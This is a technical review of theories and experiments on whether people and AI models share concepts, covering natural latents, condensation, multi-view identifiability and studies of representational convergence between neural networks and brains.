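Wentworth replied that the world comes with a strongly preferred division because causes act locally in space and time. An animal's senses pick up what is nearby and don't normally deliver a blend of five distant places. The remaining choice, how to describe each local patch, makes no difference. One reviewer remained skeptical because physicists routinely describe large groups of particles by their center of mass, and a series of small local changes can add up to one that mixes everything together. Locality seems a good enough answer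 for a person and an AI with cameras in the same building, but it is a weaker one for an AI that learns from data already combined, such as national averages.

Even if both agents divide the world in the same way, the division may be too coarse. A reader of an early post on natural latents posed a puzzle about three boxes of donuts. Each donut is big or small, and vanilla or chocolate. The ratio of big to small is the same in every box. Boxes 1 and 2 also have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate, but box 3 has a different one. Suppose nobody knows any of these ratios, and you take a large sample from each box. The size ratio is redundant, because you can estimate it from any of the samples, but it doesn't mediate between them, because the flavors from box 1 still help you predict the flavors from box 2. If you add the flavor ratio of boxes 1 and 2 to the latent, it mediates but is no longer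 redundant, because you can't learn that ratio from box 3. So the three samples have no natural latent, even though the boxes all have the same size ratio.

Another reader suggested splitting each sample into a list of sizes and a list of flavors. The size ratio is then a natural latent over the three lists of sizes, and the flavor ratio is a natural latent over the lists of flavors from boxes 1 and 2. (Condensation, a more recent theory, allows for latents that only some of the observables share.) But if you can choose which aspects to compare, almost any collection of things will have something in common. The same reader gave the example of car tires, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. The theory of natural latents would need a further rule to exclude useless splits, and it doesn't have one yet.

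### If the latents leave something unexplained

One objection to requiring mediation is that ordinary concepts don't come close to meeting the requirement. If individual people are the observables and "human" is the latent, the latent would have to explain everything that any two people have in common. But women have things in common that people in general don't, and so do children and members of an ethnic group. The latent would therefore have to include the statistics of every subgroup on Earth, which is far more than anyone means by "human".

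Wentworth answered a related question about average differences between men and women by considering large samples of people. Individuals vary a lot, but the averages stay about the same if you remove any one person. Such differences are therefore suitable for a natural latent, but the latent is still a big table of facts about groups, and the objection was that this isn't the everyday concept. It seems, then, that natural latents won't line up neatly with the words people use. This mismatch does only limited harm to translation, because a simple fact that can be learned from every sample of people, such as that humans have hearts, is redundant and needs no mediation on the human side.

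A similar problem arises in the gas example if one side of the container used to be colder than the other. The molecules still carry traces of that history, so an observer with unlimited computing power could find correlations between the two chunks that the temperature doesn't explain. Temperature wouldn't be a natural latent for this observer, but it would still be redundant, so the observer's own mediator would determine it.

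A mediation error on the AI's side is more serious. Suppose researchers can examine only part of an AI's internal state, and this part leaves 0.5 bits of the connection between X₁ and X₂ unexplained. Even with perfect redundancy, the theorem then allows up to 0.5 bits of uncertainty about V. If V is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, that is half of the total uncertainty. If V is whether the diamond is gone from a vault, and this happens one day in a thousand, the total uncertainty is only 0.011 bits, so a limit of 0.5 bits guarantees nothing.

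Researchers can make the requirement easier to meet by choosing narrower observables. Two views of the same room share a great deal of detail, and the AI's latents would have to account for nearly all of it. The weight on the pedestal and the brightness of one reflection have much less in common, so the latents would have less to account for.

### A translation can exist and still be useless

The theorem also applies when Bob's only latent is X₁, which might be just a raw recording. "Translating" from Bob's latent then means working out V from the recording, as Alice had to do. So the guarantee shows only that an AI's latents contain the information, not that the AI has the concept in any interesting sense.

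Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect more than this. A system with a bottleneck between its inputs and its predictions has to represent the information connecting them as compactly as possible, and a natural latent is the smallest variable that can hold that information. The usefulness of redundant information is another reason, since a natural latent captures all of it. Both pressures plausibly act on brains and neural networks, but neither is part of the theorem.

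Even if the AI stores something more compact than a recording, the function that turns it into V could be very complicated. Entropy doesn't measure how much computation that takes, as with the scrambled message that nobody can unscramble. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which latents, over which parts of the world. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* makes the more modest claim that the conditions let you draw some conclusions about the inside of one agent's model from simple facts about another's.

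### Latents that contain noise

So far, a redundant variable has been one that either observable nearly determines. Many useful variables aren't like this. Suppose your bathroom mirror fogs up at about the same temperature at which you get goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, the mirror doesn't help you predict whether you have goose pimples. And once you've seen the mirror, looking at your skin tells you almost nothing more about the temperature, even though you still don't know what it is.

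In this example, which comes from the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, temperature is a stochastic natural latent. A latent L is of this kind if three quantities are all close to zero:

I(X₁;X₂|L), I(L;X₂|X₁) and I(L;X₁|X₂)

The first is the mediation error again. The other two replace the redundancy condition with a weaker one, which is that someone who has seen either observable learns almost nothing more about L from the other. Researchers can test for this in a dataset fairly easily, by looking for three variables that each mediate between the other two. But the bound on translation error doesn't apply, because H(L|X₁) can be large. For that you need a deterministic natural latent, the kind in the theorem. (The symbol ∃ in the title means "there exists".)

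Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. For the mirror, the deterministic latent would be something like "cold enough to fog the glass". This is easy to show if the conditions hold exactly. The possible pairs of values for X₁ and X₂ then fall into separate blocks, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent, and any stochastic one differs from it at most by irrelevant noise, which you can discard.

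The approximate case is harder because it may not be clear which part of a latent is noise. One suggestion in the discussion of *$500 Bounty Problem*, the post that offered a prize for a proof, was to write the latent as a string of bits and keep only the first. Carol's coin shows why this is difficult. After one batch of 1,000 flips, the other batch adds about half a bit of information about the bias, so the three errors for the bias total about 1 bit. If you record only whether the bias is above one half, either batch determines the answer to within 0.04 bits, but about 3 bits of the connection between the batches go unexplained. If you sort the bias into ten equal ranges, only about 1 bit goes unexplained, but each batch leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the range because more coins are close to a boundary. The total is then about 1.6 bits. A proof has to show that some compromise of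 this sort always exists.

The prize announcement appeared in April 2025, and Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in August. The proof transformed a stochastic latent into a deterministic one through a series of steps that were each supposed to increase the error by only a small multiple. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy describe working through it for about 20 hours before they found a fatal flaw. One of the steps could, in some cases, increase the error without limit. Wentworth and Lorell added a notice to the online version of their 2025 paper that the problem was open again, but that notice is now out of date.

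By January 2026, Alfred and Jeremy had good evidence that the conjecture was true but no general proof. They searched numerically for the best deterministic and stochastic latents over pairs of yes-or-no variables, and the deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one's. With three values per variable, the worst reliable ratios were around 1.79.

Alfred and Jeremy also pointed out that two simple deterministic latents are always available. One is a constant, which is trivially redundant and has a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂). The other is a copy of one observable, which mediates perfectly but may be hard to recover from the other observable. They hoped to show that whenever both of these have large errors, every stochastic latent does too. A reader found a counterexample in two long strings of random bits whose first halves are identical and whose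 second halves are unrelated. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but the constant and the copy both have large errors.

In August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof after about a month of work with large language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem is that for any X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values, and any stochastic latent L, there is a deterministic latent D with

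I(X₁;X₂|D) + H(D|X₁) + H(D|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|L) + I(L;X₂|X₁) + I(L;X₁|X₂)]

where C is the same number in every case. Another researcher, who had independently written the conjecture in Lean, confirmed that the proof settles that version too. Lorell's value for C was 1771. Contributors soon reduced it to 698 and then to 96, and one of them proved a similar result for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. C can't be lower than about 1.95, because there are cases where the best deterministic latent is that much worse.

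A stricter version of the conjecture, which required the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. For a counterexample, let X₂ be a copy of a fair bit X₁ with occasional errors, and let L reveal X₁ on a random 1% of occasions and otherwise be blank. L mediates very slightly better than a constant does. Any deterministic latent that mediates as well as L must reveal something every time, which makes its redundancy errors at least 100 times as large as L's. Adding the errors, as Lorell's theorem does, avoids the problem because a constant is then allowed to mediate slightly worse than L.

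The theorem is more useful to a translator when C is smaller. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 0.96 bits, which is almost the 1 bit of uncertainty in a fair coin flip. A constant of 2 would guarantee at most 0.02 bits. Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5, and would also like a constructive proof, since the current one doesn't give a practical way to find the deterministic latent. That latent may also be coarser than Alice's original concept, so someone who wanted to ask the AI for the temperature might be guaranteed an answer only about whether the mirror is foggy.

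## What can be recovered when the two observers see different things?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to two agents who model the same observables, but a person and an AI often have different instruments. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who has several medical tests. An X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI scan the damage to the tissue around it, and a blood sample an infection. No single test shows everything about the patient's condition, but some facts about the patient will affect more than one test. Two bodies of theory deal with this partial overlap. Multi-view identifiability is about learning the shared variables from raw data, and condensation is about sorting information by which observables share it.

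### Four variables and two sensors

Suppose four things vary in the SmartVault: the diamond's position on a long shelf, the door's angle, the lamp's brightness and the air temperature. A person watches through a camera, whose image depends on the position, the door and the lamp. An AI uses an infrared scanner, whose output depends on the position, the door and the temperature. Nobody has labeled any of the data.

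A researcher collects many pairs, each consisting of an image and a scan from the same moment, and trains two neural networks called encoders. One encoder turns each image x₁ into two numbers between 0 and 1, and the other does the same with each scan x₂. In the method that Yao and colleagues analyze, training minimizes

L = E‖g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)‖ − H(g₁(x₁)) − H(g₂(x₂))

where g₁ and g₂ are the encoders and E is the average over all pairs. H here is the version of entropy for continuous quantities, which is highest when the outputs are spread evenly over all their possible values.

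The first term is smallest when the two outputs match. If the image encoder's output varied with the lamp, it would sometimes fail to match, because the scanner doesn't register the lamp. For the same reason, the scan encoder's output can't depend on the temperature. So at the minimum, both outputs depend only on the position and the door angle. The entropy terms prevent the encoders from matching by always producing the same two constants. Yao and colleagues prove that if the outputs fill the whole square evenly, different combinations of position and door angle must give different outputs, so the outputs keep all the information about the shared variables.

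The shared variables are then "identified up to an invertible map". If c is the true pair of position and door angle, each encoder outputs h(c), where h is some smooth function that can be undone. The output contains all the information about the pair and nothing else, but its two numbers needn't be the position and the door angle. For example, if position and door angle are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, the pairs are points spread evenly over a square. Rotating the points in the middle of the square around its center, with points closer to the center turning through larger angles, leaves them evenly spread. Encoders that output the rotated coordinates therefore have exactly the same loss as encoders that output the original ones.

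This ambiguity does limited harm because both encoders mix the shared concepts in the same way. Once the person has labeled enough images to learn a rule for reading the door angle from the image encoder's output, that rule also works on the output of the encoder for the AI's scans.

The lamp and the temperature are missing from both outputs. Yao and colleagues show that one can also isolate a variable that only one sensor registers, provided it is independent of the shared ones. In the vault, this would give a number that tracks the temperature. But the person's images contain nothing to match that number with, so it would still not be translated.

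A third sensor could separate the diamond's position from the door angle. Suppose a weather instrument in the doorway responds to the door angle and the temperature but not to the diamond. The door angle is the only variable it shares with the camera, so training on those two sensors would recover the door angle by itself. If the diamond's position is independent of the door angle, the researcher can then isolate it too.

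### How the theorems became more general

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) cites a general proof from 1999 that hidden variables can't be recovered from a single nonlinear sensor without further assumptions. For example, if two independent quantities follow bell curves of the same width, you can plot them as points and rotate the plot by any angle, and the new coordinates will also be two independent bell curves. No amount of data will therefore reveal the original axes.

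Gresele and colleagues showed in 2019 that a second view can resolve the ambiguity if it contains the same signal but is otherwise different enough. They assumed that the hidden variables are all independent of each other, which let them recover each one separately, though possibly in a different order and on a stretched or bent scale.

Variables in the real world are often not independent. An open door, for example, makes a theft more likely. In 2021, von Kügelgen and colleagues allowed the variables to depend on and even cause each other, but could then recover the shared ones only as a block. Their two views came from the same kind of sensor, like two photos of one object in different lighting. Daunhawer and colleagues extended the result to two different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a microphone, each with its own private variables. Yao and colleagues allowed any number of sensors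 that each register some of the variables, and recovered the shared block for every combination of sensors.

In simulations, Daunhawer and colleagues tried to predict the true variables from what the encoders had learned. They scored each prediction with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. Shared variables scored between 0.95 and 1.00, and variables private to one sensor scored 0.00. Some variables appeared in both views but had usually been altered in one of them. These scored 0.00 when all the variables were independent, and as much as 0.89 when the shared variables influenced them, since an encoder that captures a cause also captures something about its effects. Even without that influence, they scored 0.56 when the variables within each group were correlated, because the shared variables then contained less information and left the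 encoders with spare capacity.

A test with pictures and captions gave messier results. Each computer-generated picture showed one of seven objects, such as a cow or a teapot, and the caption always gave its shape and rough position correctly. The caption also named a color, using one of three palettes chosen at random, so the same shade could have different names. The theorem covers only the shape and position, and the encoders captured both once they had three or four output numbers. With more outputs, they also captured some of the color. They mostly discarded details found only in the picture, such as the direction of the spotlight. But they kept some information about which of five phrasings the caption used, enough to predict it with 48–80% accuracy, even though the phrasing had nothing to do with the picture. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to the phrasing being discrete, whereas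 the theorem assumes that every variable is continuous. Many questions people want to ask an AI, such as whether the diamond is in the room, also have discrete answers.

Yao and colleagues had a more serious failure. They used sets of three pictures in which the positions of things changed but the colors were meant to stay the same. In theory, the encoders should have recovered all the colors. They scored 0.92 on the background color, but only 0.32 on the object's color and 0.00 on the spotlight's. Yao and colleagues suspect this happened because they had to choose the second and third pictures from a limited stock, so the "shared" colors were only approximately the same. If that is right, the method can miss a variable that two observers share only roughly, which is probably the usual situation for a person and an AI.

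### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has a latent for every group of observables. Two observables have three latents, one for each alone and one for the pair, and three observables have seven. The main rule is that you must be able to rebuild each observable from the latents of all the groups it belongs to.

The review *Condensation* compares this to an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the clerk has a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk never carries more text than necessary. Information that helps with two questions should go in a notebook tagged with both, because otherwise the clerk would carry it twice for a visitor who asks both.

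The conditioned score measures the size of the pile. For a set of observables B, it is

score(B) = Σ H(L_A | latents of all larger groups containing A)

where L_A is the latent for group A, and the sum includes every group that has at least one member in B. Each notebook counts only for what it adds to the more general ones, since the clerk always fetches those as well. The score can't be less than H(X_B), the entropy of the observables in B, because the pile has to contain the whole answer. A condensation is perfect if the score equals this minimum for every possible B.

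In a simplified version of the vault, each of the four variables independently takes one of two equally likely values, so each carries 1 bit of information. The table compares three ways of organizing this information, with figures in bits.

| Question about | Minimum | Position and door in the shared latent | Nothing in the shared latent | Everything in the shared latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
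| The scan | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The only perfect arrangement puts both the position and the door in the shared latent. The encoders recovered this same block, and condensation doesn't separate the two variables either. If you add the weather instrument, the door goes in the latent for all three observables, the position in the one for the image and the scan, and the temperature in the one for the scan and the instrument.

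The variables don't have to be independent. If the lamp usually comes on when the door opens, so that the door predicts the lamp correctly nine times in ten, the lamp adds only 0.47 bits to the information from the door. The image's entropy and score both fall to 2.47 bits.

Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when two conditions hold. First, each observable in a group must determine the group's latent on its own. Second, a group's latent must be independent of every other latent, except those of smaller groups inside it, once you know the latents of all the larger groups that contain the group. For two observables, these conditions are redundancy and mediation, so the shared latent is a natural latent. With more observables, a natural latent corresponds to the special case in which all of them share one latent and every other latent belongs to only one observable.

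The three boxes of donuts, which had no natural latent, fit into this scheme. The latent for all three boxes contains the ratio of big to small donuts. The latent for boxes 1 and 2 contains the ratio of vanilla to chocolate in those two, and the latents for single boxes contain whatever is left.

A larger example has 36 points scattered on a plane in four clusters. The clusters form two groups, with the clusters in each group fairly close together. All four clusters have the same shape, which is either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. A good condensation has one latent for the shape, which contributes to all 36 points, one for the center of each group, one for the center of each cluster, and one for the random scatter of each point. To answer a question about one point, you need only four of these latents. Compressing all 36 points into a single code would be just as efficient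 for a question about all of them, but you would have to read the entire code to find out about one.

Even the good condensation isn't quite perfect, because a single point is enough to estimate the center of its cluster fairly well but gives almost no information about the cluster's shape. A question about that point therefore requires up to about 1.6 extra bits, the most that a choice among three shapes can contain.

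Sometimes no perfect condensation exists. One example is the staircase lamp, with the two switches and the lamp as three observables. Any two of them are independent, so no pair has any common information to put in a shared latent. Without a shared latent, answering a question about all three takes 3 bits, although together they contain only 2, since any two determine the third.

### When two condensations agree

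Eisenstat's agreement theorem applies when two agents each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. For any group of observables, one agent's latent for that group, together with its latents for all larger groups containing it, determines the other agent's corresponding latents. If there are only two observables, this follows from the theorem about natural latents, because each agent's shared latent is redundant and the other's mediates between the observables.

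The agreement is about bundles because agents can divide the same information differently. For boxes 1 and 2, one agent might record the fraction of donuts that are vanilla, and another might record how much that fraction exceeds the fraction that are big. Neither number determines the other by itself, but both agents also have a latent for the fraction that are big, which is enough to convert one number into the other.

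The result also has a version for condensations that are only nearly perfect, in which information may have leaked into the latents of neighboring groups. Recovering one agent's bundle may then require a somewhat larger bundle from the other. Sometimes no neat pairing of concepts exists. For example, two people who summarize a long random walk by noting where it was at certain times will probably choose different times. An entry in one list then won't have an exact counterpart in the other, but you could estimate it from a few of the other list's entries. Similarly, a translator might have to express one of the AI's concepts as a combination of several human ones.

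### Doubtful assumptions for a person and an AI

The multi-view theorems assume that each sensor is smooth and invertible, so its output alone is in principle enough to work out every variable it registers. Real cameras don't meet this condition if one object can hide another. A perfect fake video breaks it completely, because the image then determines only the position the video shows. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that we can recover the diamond's real position.

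They also assume that every combination of values can occur, which is false of the displayed and real positions if the training data contains no fake videos. Researchers could use the AI's internal state as one of the views instead of its sensor data, but networks discard a lot of detail as they process their input, so this state probably wouldn't be invertible either.

Another assumption is that training finds the best possible encoders, which would take unlimited data. In practice, researchers also have to guess how many variables are shared. Yao and colleagues prove a version of the result that doesn't require this number, but they describe the required optimization as impractical and treat the number as a setting to tune.

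Condensation avoids many of these problems, since it works for discrete variables and doesn't require invertible sensors. However, its agreement theorem compares two models of the same collection of observables. A person who has never seen an infrared scan has no model of scans, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the two observers in the vault. The multi-view method requires only a researcher who can collect matching pairs. If the collection is just one image and one scan, condensation adds nothing to the theory of natural latents. It becomes useful when the data is divided into many smaller observables, such as patches of an image, but the number of possible groups then grows very quickly, reaching about 69 billion for 36 points.

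The agreement theorem also requires both agents to have organized their information well, and it isn't clear why they would. The review *Condensation* points out that the theory ignores the cost of computation, and that the rule of fetching every notebook with a matching tag is somewhat artificial. A network trained only to predict accurately might store information in a form that scores poorly.

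Some early measurements suggest that the score can at least pick out sensible concepts in a small language model. The 2026 post *elementary condensation* uses the first eight words of children's stories as the observables and takes its candidate concepts from the internal state of GPT-2 small. Some candidates came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that looks for features of which only a few are active at once. These scored better than the directions along which the state varied most, which in turn scored better than random directions. The order changed in a task where the shared information was which of 50 words had appeared first. The sparse autoencoder found features that each detected a single word, whereas the directions of greatest variation split the 50 words into broad sets, which conveyed more information with the same number of features.

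These results concern how well one model's information can be organized, not whether two models agree. The author says the agreement theorem is still untested and suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points to see whether they find the same concepts for the same groups of words.

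## Do people and AI models share concepts in fact?

We can use the theorems to work out which variables two observers would share under certain conditions, but not whether real people and networks meet those conditions. To find out, researchers show the same inputs to different networks, and sometimes to people, and compare the resulting internal patterns. They usually score representational similarity, which is how alike two systems' internal patterns are over the same set of inputs.

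### Measuring similarity

A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers. You can compare two networks by checking which pictures get similar lists in each. You can't compare one network's lists directly with the other's, because one may have 768 entries and the other 4,096, and the tenth entry in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other.

Suppose three networks process photographs of a gray cat, a brown dog and a brown truck. For each pair of photographs, a researcher calculates how similar a network's two lists are, with 1 for a perfect match. This gives a similarity matrix for each network, a table with a row and a column for every picture. With three pictures, only three of the entries matter:

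| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cat and truck | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Dog and truck | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The two animals are the most similar pair in networks A and B, though by different margins. Similarity in network C seems to depend on color.

Nearest-neighbor overlap doesn't depend on the margins. For each picture, you list its k nearest neighbors in each network, find the fraction of neighbors the two lists share, and average over all the pictures. With k = 1, networks A and B agree completely, because in both the cat's nearest neighbor is the dog, the dog's is the cat, and the truck's is the dog. In network C, the dog's nearest neighbor is the truck instead, so C's overlap with A is 2/3.

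Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the similarities themselves. You first center each matrix, by subtracting from every entry the average of its row and the average of its column and then adding back the average of the whole matrix. If K and L are the two centered matrices,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all the entries. The result is 1 if the matrices have the same pattern. Here it is 0.86 for A and B, and 0.47 for A and C.

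A score of 0.47 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated networks would score. If you shuffle the names on network C's pictures at random, its average overlap with A is 0.5 and its average CKA is 0.59. So A and C agree slightly more than chance by one measure and less than chance by the other. The problem is usually less severe than it looks with only three pictures, but it has mattered in real studies too.

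### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that networks share concepts. It proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. In the analogy, training data are the shadows, and the networks gradually recover the things that cast them.

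Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a standard set of visual tasks had similar representations, while those of the weaker models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, so each model produced a similarity matrix for the same list of items. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbors for each item overlapped with those of the vision models.

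However, the highest overlap was only 0.16 out of 1. Chance would give about 0.01, so the two kinds of model had something in common, but on average more than eight of every ten neighbors differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. A representation that has to serve many tasks can take fewer forms. Larger models are better at finding the best solution, if there is one. Training also seems to favor simple solutions, which leaves fewer to choose from.

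They also prove a result for an idealized world, about networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. In such a network, the similarity between two observations approaches their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often two observations occur together than they would by chance. For example, if thunder and lightning occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information is 3 bits. If each sensor gives a different reading for every event, these frequencies are the same for all sensors. Networks that learn from a camera and from a microphone therefore end up with the same similarity matrix.

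Real sensors lose information, which is also a problem for the theorems about learning from several sensors. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to convey in a picture. They suggest that the information two inputs share limits how similar their representations can become. In line with this, they found that language and vision models agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

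### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways that a larger model can get a higher similarity score without being more similar to the network it is compared with. The first is through width, the number of entries in a network's lists. When the lists are long and the pictures are few, unrelated networks score as similar by chance, and their CKA grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries divided by the number of pictures. This ratio was as high as 8 in the comparison of language and vision models. The second is through depth, the number of layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances to match well by luck.

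To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues reassign the captions to the pictures at random and then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and find the score t that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if that is negative. A CKA of 0.5 would become 0.17 if t were 0.4.

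They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on an overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

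*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that CKA and nearest-neighbor overlap differ in two ways at once. CKA covers all pairs of items instead of just close ones, and it also depends on how far apart they are. To separate the two differences, the paper compares networks by their minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items. It counts how many links two trees share, regardless of the links' lengths. After correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models still had significantly similar trees, and larger models generally had more similar ones.

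Agreement on distances was much weaker. The study by You and colleagues recalculated both measures so that a shared link or neighbor counted for less if the two networks disagreed about its distance. In one version, a 5% disagreement reduced its weight to about 0.6. That version cut the neighbor score to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. A version ten times as strict left about 6% of each, and the advantage of larger models also shrank.

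I̶t is not obvious that the tree captures much beyond close neighbors, though.

The tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbor, which helps explain why the two measures had a correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

### Testing on millions of pictures

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two models may agree on nearest neighbors just because there are few candidates. If the collection contains only two cars, each car's nearest neighbor will probably be the other one. In a collection of millions, the models might make different but sensible matches. A vision model might match a car with another photographed from the same angle, while a language model might match the car's caption with one that names the same make.

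In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this with one vision model and one language model. The models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbors with 1,024 pictures, and 0.8% with 15 million.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that part of this drop comes from the test becoming stricter. The ten nearest neighbors among 15 million pictures are much closer to the original than the ten nearest among 1,024, so the models have to match on finer details. Koepke and colleagues' results support this, since the overlap stayed stable when they always compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbors. But strictness can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Words and pictures therefore seem to lead models to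 arrange the details differently.

This also changes what the earlier results mean. The local agreement that Gröger and colleagues describe is agreement about fairly broad groups, since ten neighbors out of 1,024 is about 1%.

Poor captions explain only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for a set of labeled photographs, and found that agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They then ranked all pairs of photographs by distance in each model and compared the rankings. Vision and language models agreed only 51–58% as much as two vision models did. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77–85%. So vision and language models do agree on some distinctions finer than broad categories.

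Koepke and colleagues also checked whether better language models still agree more with vision models. Among 55 language models, those that outperformed the ones in the 2024 study did not continue its trend on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, but partly continued it on tests of text prediction and common sense. The researchers kept the vision models fixed, so better vision models might still increase agreement.

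A more modest version of the original claim still holds. Models trained on pictures and models trained on text agree far more than chance would predict about roughly which things belong together.

### A proof that training can produce agreement

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove that the agreement can be exact in deep linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Fixed matrices before and after these layers stand in for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks can differ in width and depth, and they can receive the same data in different forms, as long as a reversible linear transformation converts one form into the other. If both networks reach the solution that ordinary training tends to produce, every layer of one has the same similarity matrix as every layer of the other, apart from an overall scale.

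Fitting the data well doesn't guarantee that a model shares concepts with people. You can scramble the output of one layer and have the next layer undo the scrambling, which changes the network's internal representation but not its answers. Almost all networks that fit the data perfectly therefore have internal representations that don't match each other.

The agreement comes from stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network in small steps based on random samples of the data. To a good approximation, this method also penalizes solutions for which the adjustments would be large. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the right answer is four times the input. The weights 1 and 4 fit the data as well as 2 and 2. But the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 17 for the first pair and 8 for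 the second, so training moves toward 2 and 2. In larger networks, the same penalty determines everything about the representation except its rotation and scale.

Ziyin and Chuang list six ways the result can break:

- Training includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.
- The training steps are infinitely small and involve no randomness, so each network keeps traces of its starting weights.
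- Training gets stuck at a solution that isn't the best one.
- The matching solution is so sensitive to small changes in the weights that training can't settle there, a limit known as the edge of stability.
- The networks have to give their answers in different forms.
- Each network's data contains relevant features that the other's lacks.

A person and an AI will nearly always differ in the last two respects, and brains may not learn by a similar method. The proof also complicates the Platonic interpretation, because the two networks match for a reason other than the three that Huh and colleagues suggested. Their training method tends to reach some solutions rather than others that are equally good, so agreement between networks can come partly from how people train them.

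### Comparing networks with people

Chen and Bonner (2025, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*) compared vision networks with brain scans, using more than 200,000 dimensions, which are separate directions in which a layer's activity varies from one picture to another. Some of the networks differed only in their random starting weights, some in their architecture, and some in the task they had learned. Chen and Bonner measured how well they could predict each dimension from the other networks' activity, and separately from the brain activity of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs.

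Most dimensions were specific to one network and had no counterpart in the brain. But the few that appeared in nearly every network were also the most similar to brain activity. The correlation between how widely a dimension was shared and how similar it was to brain activity ranged from 0.61 to 0.68 in the three groups of networks. Part of this was because widely shared dimensions also tend to vary most, and controlling for that reduced the correlation to between 0.29 and 0.40.

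Untrained networks also shared dimensions, because photographs have regular patterns that survive random processing. These dimensions were much less similar to brain activity, so a dimension that many networks share isn't necessarily one that people share.

Chen and Bonner also found that keeping only the ten or so most widely shared dimensions of a network had little effect on its overall similarity to the brain. But ten dimensions are a small part of human vision. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the brain spreads information about a scene over thousands of dimensions, and that different people share them.

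In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) analyzed 162 vision models, using 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, to find out what the shared dimensions represent. They split each model's similarity matrix into 50 dimensions and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. The highest score was 0.54 out of 1, while repeated analyses of the same model typically gave about 0.84.

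Mahner and colleagues showed people the photographs that ranked highest on each of 1,059 dimensions and asked what the photographs had in common. People saw no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% grouped photographs at least partly by meaning, such as animals or food. An earlier study of a few networks, by some of the same researchers, had found mostly visual properties instead.

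They also compared the models with people's choices in an odd-one-out task. Each person saw three objects and picked the one least like the other two. You can get a model's choice from its similarity matrix by finding the most similar pair and picking the remaining object. Network A would pick the truck, as most people probably would, and network C would pick the cat. On average, the more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted the human choice 42% of the time and the other half 37%, where guessing would give 33%. The shared dimensions are thus more human, but not by much. (No model could reach 100%, because people don't always agree with each other.)

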